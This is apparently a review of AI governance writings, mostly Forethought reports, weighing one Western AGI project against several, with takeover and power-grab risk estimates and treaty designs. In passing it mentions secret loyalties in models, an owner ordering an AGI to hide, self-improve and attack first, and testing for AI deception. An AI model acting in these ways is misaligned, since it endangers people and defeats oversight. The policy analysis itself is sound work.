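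*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if Western developers merged. They would have much less reason to race each other, but the effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooled computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a project created to beat China could be politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more serious attacks.

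Forethought considers concentration of power the clearest drawback of a single Western project. No Western competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty in the project's models, and no competitive pressure would force it to sell its best ones. Rules could require it to share access, but a government can repeal rules more easily than a company can get rid of its competitors.

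Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and people who think the risk is higher may disagree. Suppose merging cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and added four percentage points to the risk of a power grab. Someone who put the takeover risk at 8% would gain less than two points from the merger and should oppose it. Someone who put it at 50% would gain ten and should support it. (Forethought doubts that merging would reduce takeover risk by much, which would weaken the case for it at either figure.)

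*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a reason to keep the number of projects small. The post assumes that AGIs follow their owners' orders and that more and more people own one. Sooner or later, an owner tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and attack first. If each owner had a 1% chance per year of doing this, the yearly risk would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred. The author thinks a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, as nine nuclear powers have done so far, but not indefinitely.

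That argument holds only if the attacker in a war between AIs has an advantage over the defender, either because attacking is easier or because the more intelligent side usually wins. The attacker must also be able to prepare in secret or with few resources. If an attack required large, visible factories, the other owners would have time to respond.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that spreading AI is risky but argues that a single project has dangers at least as serious. The struggle to control it would favor ruthless people, and it would have fewer testers looking for deception than a whole industry has. Even the prospect of its success might provoke a preemptive attack. The post suggests that AI assistants could negotiate agreements for their owners and read each other's code to check that each will keep its word. This could ease the commitment problem if an assistant could prove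 that the code it shows is the code it runs. It would do little about someone who wants to release a virus and has no interest in a deal. (The post also invites applications to the Foresight Institute, which funds projects of this kind.)

*All Watched Over* (2026) likewise denies that access to advanced AI must be limited to the government and a few laboratories. It argues that people and legislators can choose how to balance efficiency, safety and autonomy. Markets needn't drive them to give up control, it says, because an economy ultimately depends on what people value. This is a fair reply while people still have money and votes, but in gradual disempowerment, money and votes lose much of their influence.

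The number of organisations that train the most powerful models can also differ from the number that use them. Forethought suggests a central project that only trains and safety-tests basic models, while many private companies adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, each needing a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The government could also make the leader sell its rivals somewhat weaker models to limit its lead. These designs address both racing and monopoly, but somebody would have to enforce them against very powerful organisations, and wide access would still help criminals. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers having governments develop AGI together, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for this.

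Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between one project and several. A single project could answer to courts and share its models widely, or it could give a few officials unchecked power. Several projects could work under rules that prevent dangerous shortcuts, or under rules that waste safety researchers' time. Both depend heavily on the American government's competence, so if it couldn't regulate five companies well, it would probably struggle to run one project well.
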